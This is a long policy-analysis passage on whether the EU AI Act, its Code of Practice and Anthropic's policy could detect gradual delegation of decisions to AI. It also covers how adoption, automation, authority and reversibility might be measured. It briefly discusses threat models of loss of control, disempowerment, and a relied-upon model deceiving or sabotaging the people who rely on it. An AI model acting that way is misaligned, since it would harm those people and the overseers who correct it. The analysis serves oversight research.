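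The main obstacle is the requirement for high-impact capabilities. Sorting job applications does not take a cutting-edge model, and many of the systems in the case may not use a general-purpose model at all. Those that do may run on an old one. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes a "moving target problem", in which newer models cause an older one to lose its classification although its risks and uses have not changed. A model released in 2030 could lose its classification in 2036 while making more decisions than ever.

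Even a provider whose model stays in the category might see nothing unusual. Suppose that each system always decides nine in ten of the cases it receives and leaves the rest to people, while the organisations that use such systems go from handling 11 per cent of all cases in 2029 to 78 per cent by the end of 2038. The share of all cases decided by the systems then rises from about 10 per cent to about 70 (0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.10, and 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70), but every provider would still record a steady 90 per cent. The entire rise comes from adoption, so measuring it requires figures from organisations that have not adopted the software as well as from those that have.

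Premise 2 is therefore correct for this case. The definition allows a regulator to consider society as a whole, but it ties the risk to frontier models.

### Adoption rates as evidence

Premise 3 describes what reviewers have done so far more accurately than what the rules allow. Article 112 requires the Commission to take into account the findings of "other relevant bodies or sources" (European Commission online edition), which could include a statistics office or a university research group. In the first annual review, however, the Commission relied on consultations and news reports.

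That review also contains the clearest sign that officials might look at delegation. The European Commission wrote that it would monitor "potential relevant changes in the use of AI systems" before its 2026 assessment, and that the AI Office would closely follow deployment in essential services, which include welfare and credit. The Commission stated these intentions without naming an indicator. The Office also plans to focus on uses missing from Annex III and on data about actual harm, but the ten-year case includes few such uses and little such data.

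The Code goes further by saying, in Recital (g), that signatories should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. This would work well in the ten-year case for anyone who had the figures. The share is 10 per cent at the start of 2029 and 22 per cent at the start of 2031, so a straight line through the two points reaches 70 per cent by the end of 2038.

The more detailed headings in Appendix 1 of the Code fit gradual delegation well. The types of risk listed there include risks to society as a whole, and the examples include democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power. The possible sources of risk include the level of human oversight, the number of business users and end users, and interactions with other AI systems. The appendix also covers whether a risk grows with a model's reach and whether the damage would be hard to reverse.

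A signatory has to go through these headings for each model, and a conscientious one could conclude that widespread delegation is a systemic risk. It would then have to analyse the risk, perhaps with the surveys and forecasts the Code suggests. But a company could also conclude that its own model contributes too little to delegation to pose a systemic risk. Only four risks are compulsory, and the closest of them, loss of control, concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It may not cover the ten-year case, in which people can still shut down every model.

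The Code could also bring gradual delegation to light even if no company looks for it voluntarily. Signatories must consider relevant information that the AI Office or its scientific panel gives them. If the Office published an estimate of delegation across the EU, every signatory would have to take it into account, but nothing requires the Office to produce one.

### A threshold for reliance

Nobody has to record how many decisions people made before a system was introduced. Some existing reviews have baselines for other things. A provider checks a hiring system against its documented error rate, and Anthropic used to compare the help an attacker could get from a model with the help available from online resources in 2023.

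Researchers could easily detect a rise of six points a year by drawing a random sample of 1,000 decisions each year. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points between two years, so they would detect the rise in most years and could not miss it over three. But nobody has to draw this sample, and slower or patchier changes would be harder to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of human control over weapons may go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests methods like those of longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time and therefore need a baseline.

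A fixed limit can replace a baseline for detecting gradual delegation, because even a slow increase can cross it. Anthropic's policy has something like this limit in its table of thresholds, which is headed "Capability or usage threshold" and includes an entry for AI systems that are "highly relied on". A model could therefore reach that threshold partly because people had come to depend on it, even if the model itself had not changed. No other threshold in the policy can be reached this way.

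Besides being relied on, the system must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and deceive people, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models used inside AI companies, and perhaps later to those used in government. A model that ran a national welfare system might one day qualify, but a few hundred ordinary programs that each rank job applications would not, because Anthropic is concerned here with a model that turns against the people relying on it, and every system in the ten-year case does what its owners want.

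The threshold also has no number, so "highly relied on" could mean half the decisions in a ministry or nearly all of them, and Anthropic decides which. Anthropic judges reliance on its own models, so customers who split their work among five developers could depend on AI completely without relying highly on any one developer. Premise 4 therefore holds, although Anthropic's wording shows that a developer can include reliance in a threshold.

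### Who would have to act

Suppose the Commission did include the figure in its 2033 evaluation, when the share would be about 38 per cent. Under Article 112(10), the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals" to amend the Act, taking into account developments in technology, the effects of AI on safety and rights, and "the state of progress in the information society". This is the broadest language in the review clause, and the provision applies to every review in the article. A rise from 10 to 38 per cent is certainly a development in society.

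But the Commission decides what is necessary, and it could say, as it did in its first review, that it needs more experience. It would also have to decide what to propose if every company were complying with the law and there were no recorded harms.

Measure 4.2 of the Code contains the firmest duty to act. A signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The signatory sets the criteria for what is acceptable, normally as levels of capability, but it can define them another way for risks such as gradual delegation.

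Even a company that took this duty seriously could do little about the total share of decisions that are automated. Suppose that five developers supply the models behind these decisions equally, so that by the end of 2038 each accounts for 14 of the 70 percentage points. If one of them decides that this is too much and withdraws from hiring, credit and welfare, its customers switch to the other four and the share stays at 70 per cent. The duty would work as intended if the risk came from a defect in that developer's model, but here the risk comes from the total share.

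Premise 5 therefore holds, with the small qualification that the Commission must at least consider whether a proposal is necessary. The argument as a whole shows that the Commission and the signatories of the Code could all go ten years without looking for gradual delegation and break no rule. It does not show that the provisions cannot detect gradual delegation, because the Commission is legally free to look for it and the signatories have some reason to.

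### Is this a job for product-safety law?

One could object that the AI Act was never meant to detect gradual delegation. It relies on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market and borrows much of its structure from product safety law. Rules for approving cars do not measure how many people have stopped walking to work, and transport surveys do that well enough. On this view, statistics offices, parliaments and sector regulators already watch for broad social change, and the job should stay with them.

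The first half of the objection is sound. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that product-safety standards focus on technical measures and will never be enough alone, because most risks from AI depend on the organisations and people around the technology. It suggests the Code as one place for broader measures. A regulator who held each provider responsible for the whole labour market would also be asking for information that providers do not have.

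The second half is only partly right. In the ten-year case, a banking supervisor could find out how lenders decide on loans, a parliament could question the welfare minister, and a statistics office could ask companies whether they use AI. These bodies have powers that the AI Office lacks. But each would see only one part of the change, and a count of companies that use AI would be weak evidence of how much they delegate to it, because a company that lets software decide one application in ten counts the same as one that lets it decide all of them.

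Parliaments and courts have caught harmful automation before. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, used software to demand repayments from welfare recipients, often unlawfully, after officials had cut back human checks. Complaints, court cases and parliamentary inquiries exposed it, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023, several years after it began. This supports the objection, since no AI law was involved. The example is less reassuring about the ten-year case, in which the systems work properly and there are few victims to complain.

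Article 112 already requires the Commission to consider other bodies' findings, so the Commission could combine them. The objection is therefore a good reason not to add a large new monitoring system to the AI Act, but a weaker reason to assume that anyone is already combining the findings.

### Detecting delegation is not detecting harm

The rise from 10 to 70 per cent might be an improvement. If people get 12 per cent of these decisions wrong and software gets 8 per cent wrong, then out of every 10,000 decisions, 1,160 would be wrong in 2029 (0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 800) and 920 at the end of 2038 (0.3 × 1,200 + 0.7 × 800). Delegation would have spared 240 people a wrong decision, so in this example a reviewer who treated the 70 per cent as a sign of harm would be mistaken.

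*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how individuals use AI assistants, similarly does not treat deferring to an assistant as a problem in itself. The researcher Tom Davidson goes further in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI systems that share human goals and are better at pursuing them could be a grave mistake.

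Reviewers would therefore need to weigh benefits as well as risks. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) criticises the AI Act for having no mechanism for this. That is slightly too harsh, because under Article 7(2) the Commission must also consider a system's benefits for individuals, groups and society at large. But the Commission does this only when it considers changing Annex III, so once automated hiring was on that list, nobody would weigh its benefits against its risks.

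Delegation may also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment. It uses that term only when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify.

By that standard, the ten-year case is far from permanent disempowerment, because people can still vote, change the law and switch the systems off. But reversing the delegation would get harder. If a welfare agency needed 9,000 caseworkers in 2029 and only 3,000 by the end of 2038, it would have to recruit and train 6,000 people to work as it did before. It could do this in a few years, but probably not in the middle of a crisis.

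Tracking the share may still be useful, even though the objection is right that the share alone does not prove harm. Financial supervisors track household debt, which does not prove harm by itself either, but they have past crises to guide them.

### Critics of the disempowerment hypothesis

How much the total matters depends partly on whether gradual disempowerment is a real danger. Davidson accepts some of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe but doubts that it would disempower everyone. In his view, some people would still receive income from capital even if people stopped earning wages, and those with money would still choose what to read and watch even if AI produced most culture. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

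He expects the same forces to concentrate power among a few people instead. He guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If he is right, a review that measured only the share of automated decisions would miss the more important question of who controls the software. If 70 per cent of decisions were automated, for example, control would be more concentrated with three suppliers than with three hundred.

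Defenders of the hypothesis answer that income from capital is safe only as long as the state protects property, and that someone who loses their savings and cannot earn a wage has nothing to fall back on. They add that culture also shapes what people want, so an AI that produces most of it could influence the consumers who are supposed to keep it in check. They also argue that a person who is formally in charge may have little real power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

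The example of the king also supports the critics. English and French kings lost much of their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, which looks closer to a sudden takeover than to a drift that nobody noticed. The defenders' point about formal power is still a good one, because it explains why a legal right to overrule software would not prove that anyone in the ten-year case was in control.

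Davidson's doubts also depend heavily on AI systems doing what people intend. Later in his notes, he tries to build the strongest version of the hypothesis and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, companies gain an advantage by using AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify their actions. *Who's in Charge?* suggests an early stage of such a process, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams' output reflects human values less well.

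In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection to the hypothesis. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens disempowerment and leave out feedback that slows it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising, and fighting back. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because conflict over AI could reverse the trend or break it suddenly.

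This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends a linear trend for decades, including the ten-year case. A union might strike over automated hiring in 2032, or a court might forbid automated welfare decisions. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed or that it would aim at the right target. People resist changes they can see, and a rise in delegation spread over hundreds of systems is harder to see than a factory closure.

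#### Whether society can wait

Davidson also argues that most work on slow disempowerment can wait because people could respond to it gradually. They could study it as it happened, with more evidence than they have now and powerful AI to help, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to react.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which gathered and refined the opinions of 272 specialists over several rounds. One participant expected the loss of human agency to be badly neglected over the next five years, and thought this might be the only period in which people could still prevent the worst outcomes. Another put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent if nothing changes and 5 per cent with pragmatic safeguards, saying that cheap measures rarely address gradual disempowerment. These are individual judgements that can't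 be tested from the comments.

Davidson's case for waiting is reasonable if people will know when to stop waiting. Powerful AI could help them analyse the trend, but only if somebody has collected the data. In the ten-year case, a rejected applicant knows about one application, a bank about its own loans, and a developer about its own customers, so none of them can tell when software begins to make most of the decisions in 2035.

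## What a review of delegation itself would measure

To find out when software begins to make most decisions, someone would have to decide what to count and then count it. Discussions of how far AI has spread often confuse four quantities, which bank lending can illustrate.

| Quantity | What it measures | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Who uses AI | The bank uses AI to assess loans |
| Automation | The share of tasks that AI completes without a person | Software handles 60 of every 100 applications alone |
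| Authority | The share of decisions by AI that no person can or does overturn | Staff overturn 1 of those 60, so 59 stand |
| Reversibility | Whether people could take the work back, and how quickly | The bank would need eight months to hire and train enough loan officers |

Adoption and automation can move separately. If everyone at the bank used AI only to check spelling, adoption would be complete and automation close to zero. In the ten-year example, the rise to 70 per cent is a rise in automation because nobody looks at those cases before the decision takes effect, although people can still appeal. If appeals overturned one automated decision in a hundred, the software's decision would stand in 69.3 per cent of all cases (0.7 × 0.99).

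### Adoption

Adoption is by far the best measured of the four. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their functions. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share of businesses that had used AI rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share recently averaged 40.7 per cent among businesses with at least 250 employees.

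Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks businesses once a year whether they use AI. It found that 8.0 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20.0 per cent in 2025.

Other surveys give very different figures for the same country and season. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
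|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Businesses that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Much of the gap comes from the difference between counting firms and counting workers. Suppose a town has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 per cent of firms use AI, but about half of workers (1,000 of 1,990) work for a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent of the workforce.

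The unit explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment, which raises the 18 per cent only to 32 per cent. Allen suggests that the Census Bureau's respondents may report only substantial uses of AI, that some don't know what their colleagues use, and that executives may feel pressure to say yes.

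The polling company Gallup surveys a random sample of employees from its panel about their own AI use. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent every day. The share of employees counted as AI users therefore varies more than threefold depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted.

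None of these figures shows how much work people delegate to AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that only 9 per cent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If delegation is equally concentrated, reviewers could learn more by studying a few occupations closely than by calculating another national average.

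### Automation

AI companies are best placed to observe automation, because they can analyse what customers ask their models to do. Anthropic publishes such an analysis, the Economic Index, several times a year. A classifier (software that sorts text into categories) labels each conversation with Claude as automation, where the user contributes little or nothing after the request, or augmentation, where the user and Claude work together.

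In September 2025, Anthropic found automated patterns in 77 per cent of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. The share was about 50 per cent on Anthropic's website. The automated share can also fall. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had increased slightly in both places.

The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out by itself, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the ordinary chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. The median user of the chat and office products went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce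 a blog post, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt.

A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models. This suggests that people can delegate more because a company has redesigned its product, even when the model it tests under its framework hasn't changed.

The index has several limits as a measure of automation:

- Its definition is loose. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automating the task, although that person reads every draft.
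- It covers one company's customers. In the survey that accompanies the June edition, about 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employees.
- It gives shares of Claude's conversations, not of all work. If businesses doubled their use of Claude and the automated share stayed at 77 per cent, they would be automating twice as much and the index would show no change.
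- Anthropic chooses what to publish. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company benefits from presenting its technology as revolutionary.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* comes closer to measuring a share of all work. It gives each task in an occupation a weight of one if Claude's users automate it and a half if they do it together with Claude, then averages these weights by the time each task takes. If 40 per cent of an occupation's time goes to automated tasks, 30 per cent to shared ones and 30 per cent to tasks without AI, it would score 0.55 (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3). But a task counts once enough people do it with Claude, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI, so the score is better at showing where automation has begun than how far it has spread.

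### Authority

Nobody regularly measures how much authority is delegated to AI across an economy. The closest thing to an official figure comes from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms said that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These figures offer limited reassurance because the survey counted uses, so a system that blocks thousands of card payments a day counted the same as one that summarises meetings. Firms also described how they had designed their systems, which may differ from how staff use them.

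Most figures on how often people overrule software cover a single system. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise a score, but the auditing group Eticas reported in 2022 that they kept the program's score in about 95 per cent of cases.

Such a figure could mean that the program is right 95 per cent of the time or that the officers have stopped questioning it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that better AI makes the two harder to tell apart, because a more capable system's mistakes look more convincing. As models improve, people will probably overrule them less often, whether or not anyone is still checking.

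An inspector could plant errors as one way to separate the explanations. Airport security staff are already tested like this, with software that puts images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. The inspector could add 200 wrong recommendations to a recruitment department's files, count how many the recruiters caught, and remove the rest before they affected anyone. The recruiters in the earlier hiring example would have caught about 150 when they read every file, and about 15 once they read one in ten. The AI Act does not require such a test.

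AI companies may show where authority is heading because they use their own products so heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They had started building tools to monitor the agents instead. This may be a sensible way to supervise, but an employee who sees only what the tools flag can't overturn a decision they miss. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer, so its figures are a poor guide to typical offices today.

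People also give AI authority over their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* found users who asked an assistant to write complete scripts for personal decisions involving their values, and appeared to follow them word for word. Conversations that could disempower the user became more common over time in data from users who had given feedback, but these users may not be typical, and the researchers don't know what caused the increase.

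### Reversibility

Reversibility has the least data, although one of the most worrying claims about AI depends on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "enfeeblement", in which people lose skills by delegating, then delegate more because they have lost those skills. They might also lose the ability to recognise bad advice, in which case losing reversibility would lead to losing authority.

In an early measurement of how delegation affects skill, Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could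 explain part of the drop, but it is still better evidence than asking people whether their skills have declined.

In Anthropic's survey for its June index, 68 per cent of respondents said they were learning more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the others. Anthropic concedes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out an erosion of skill. A survey might not detect such a loss, since doctors who find fewer growths, for example, presumably don't notice the ones they miss.

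Taking work back from AI also requires people who can do it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring, and many of the most valuable uses involved reorganising jobs around AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. A company that hires fewer beginners keeps its experienced people for now, so it could return to its old way of working more easily next year than in fifteen years, when many of them will have retired. Standard employment figures would not show how easily it could go back.

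An organisation could test reversibility by switching off the AI for a day and recording how much work staff completed and how many mistakes they made. Pilots practise manual flying in simulators for a similar reason. If a benefits office processed 90 per cent of its usual cases without AI in 2027 but only 40 per cent in 2031, it would know it was becoming dependent on AI, even if the AI had never failed.

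### Why the baseline matters

Even a perfect measurement needs something to compare it with. In the ten-year case, the automated share rises by six percentage points a year. Suppose a review raises an alarm when it finds a rise of at least ten points.

| Frequency of review | Compared with | Rise found | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | The previous year | 6 points each time | Never |
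| Every year | A fixed starting year | 6 points, then 12 | Year 2 |
| Every four years | The previous review | 24 points | Year 4 |

More frequent reviews can therefore miss more. If each review is compared only with the previous one, it triggers an alarm only when the share of decisions made by software has risen by at least ten percentage points since then. A yearly review would miss any steady rise below 10 points a year, while a four-yearly one would miss only those below 2.5. At nine points a year, software could go from making 10 per cent of decisions to making all of them in ten years without the yearly review ever triggering an alarm.

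Lowering the yearly alarm threshold to 2.5 points could fix this, but it would also cause false alarms. If reviewers drew a random sample of 1,000 decisions each year and the true share stayed at 50 per cent, they would still find a rise of more than 2.5 points about one year in eight. A sample of 10,000 would almost eliminate these false alarms, but reviewers would have to check ten times as many decisions. If they instead compare each year with a fixed starting year, they can keep the higher threshold and the smaller sample.

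With a fixed baseline, the alarm goes off every year from year two onwards, and people learn to ignore it. Reviewers could instead raise the alarm each time the figure rises another ten points above its starting-year level. In the ten-year case, that would happen in years 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

The same thing happens with real data. Eurostat's figures for EU businesses rose by 5.5 points in 2024 and 6.5 points in 2025, so a ten-point alarm would not have gone off in either year, although the total rise since 2023 was 12 points. In Gallup's surveys, the result also depends on the quarter. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put use at work at 40 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 45 per cent in the third. It was 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and 53 per cent in the third. The yearly rise of 12 points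 in the second quarter would set off the alarm, but the rise of 8 points in the third would not. In both quarters, the rise since 2023, when Gallup first asked and got 21 per cent (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*), would be far above the limit.

#### When the question changes

A baseline is only useful while the question stays the same, and the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it asked about "any of its business functions". Willison shows that about 12 per cent of the largest businesses said yes in September 2025, and about 30 per cent by February 2026. Some of that increase was real, but nobody can say how much because the wording changed in between.

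The second change was political. In September 2026 President Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of businesses are now unsure. According to Allen, the share was about 10 to 11 per cent at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Still, the unsure share is now almost twice the rise in adoption between November 2025 and October 2026.

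Statisticians can protect a baseline by asking half the sample the old question and the other half the new one for at least one round, and using the difference to link the two series. This adds little to the survey's cost, but someone has to plan it before the wording changes.

### Proposals for watching society as a whole

#### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues also proposed ways to test the disempowerment hypothesis. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content people still create. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts and policymaking and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand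 the law.

The indicators of corporate decisions and unsupervised spending would measure authority, which the existing surveys neglect. Legislative complexity is a weaker indicator because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

Statistics offices are well placed to collect the economic data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* recommends that the Census Bureau add a question on AI spending to its main yearly survey of businesses. The bureau was planning to remove a question on software spending to save respondents time.

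The burden on businesses is small for a country the size of the United States. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) estimates that a business takes ten minutes to answer a set of supplementary questions. Allen reports about 20,000 replies every two weeks in late 2025. At that rate, a full 12-week cycle would take American businesses about 20,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for eleven people.

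Privacy may be the harder problem. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, explains that AI makes it easier to identify individual people and businesses from published statistics. It objects to a recent order that limits the Census Bureau to two of the oldest and crudest methods of preventing such identification. With weaker tools, the bureau may have to publish less detail, and a company is less likely to reveal how many decisions it leaves to AI if competitors might work out its answer from the statistics.

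Companies could also manipulate the figures, because "primarily" can be interpreted so broadly. If a manager signs a decision that AI has prepared in full, the company can report it as a human decision.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the hypothesis neglects resistance. That is a reason to count reversals of delegation too, such as companies that have taken work back from AI. Including them would improve the indicators even for people who believe the hypothesis, because indicators that can only show decline are bad evidence that it is happening.

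Like unemployment statistics, these numbers would have some value because they would inform voters, journalists and ministers, but no one would have to act on them.

#### Surveillance modelled on finance

Some researchers would borrow from bank supervision, where public bodies monitor the whole system as well as each institution. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, which draws on finance among other fields, proposes closer coordination between regulators and broader assessments that include collective harms. Financial authorities have begun to monitor AI across their own sector. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, published indicators for monitoring how banks and insurers adopt AI and how far they depend on the same few suppliers. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of this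 monitoring and lacked comparable data and agreed definitions.

If the model were extended to hiring or welfare, organisations would have to report automated decisions in a standard form to their own regulator, and a central body would add up the results. The central body could issue warnings, and the regulators would have to act on them or explain why they had not. Of the three proposals, only this one would require anyone to respond.

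It would also be the most expensive if every employer had to report, but sampling would cost much less. If inspectors spent an hour on each decision, a yearly EU-wide sample of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions in each of hiring, credit and welfare would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff. Separate results for each of the 27 member states would take 81,000 hours, or about fifty staff. Getting access to the files would probably be harder than paying for the inspectors, because the files contain sensitive details about applicants, and recording how long a recruiter spends on each file amounts to surveillance of the recruiter.

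Gaming the figures would become a serious problem once a regulator attached consequences to them. Suppose a bank had to keep automated decisions below half of its total. It could pay a clerk to click "approve" on every recommendation, and its reported automation would fall from 70 per cent to zero even though the software decided as much as before. The regulator would also have to measure who actually makes the decisions, for instance by planting errors in the recommendations to see whether the clerk checks them.

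#### Recurring international assessments

The International AI Safety Report borrows its approach from climate science, where experts regularly assess the published research for governments. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, more than a hundred experts contribute, and about thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations have nominated advisers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, published in February 2026, includes a chapter on risks to human autonomy, which covers loss of skill and excessive trust in AI. In August 2025 the United Nations also created a 40-member scientific panel that is to report every year.

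These assessments are inexpensive, and they raise few privacy concerns because the experts use published research. But the experts collect no data of their own, so they can describe a trend in authority or reversibility only after someone else has measured it. If developers supply most of the evidence on how people use AI, the assessments will reflect what developers choose to publish.

The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to respond to it. This makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to endorse the same findings. The editors could keep it that way and still make the report much more useful for detecting gradual delegation. They could print the same few indicators in every edition, next to their values in a fixed starting year, and leave a blank wherever nobody has collected the figure.
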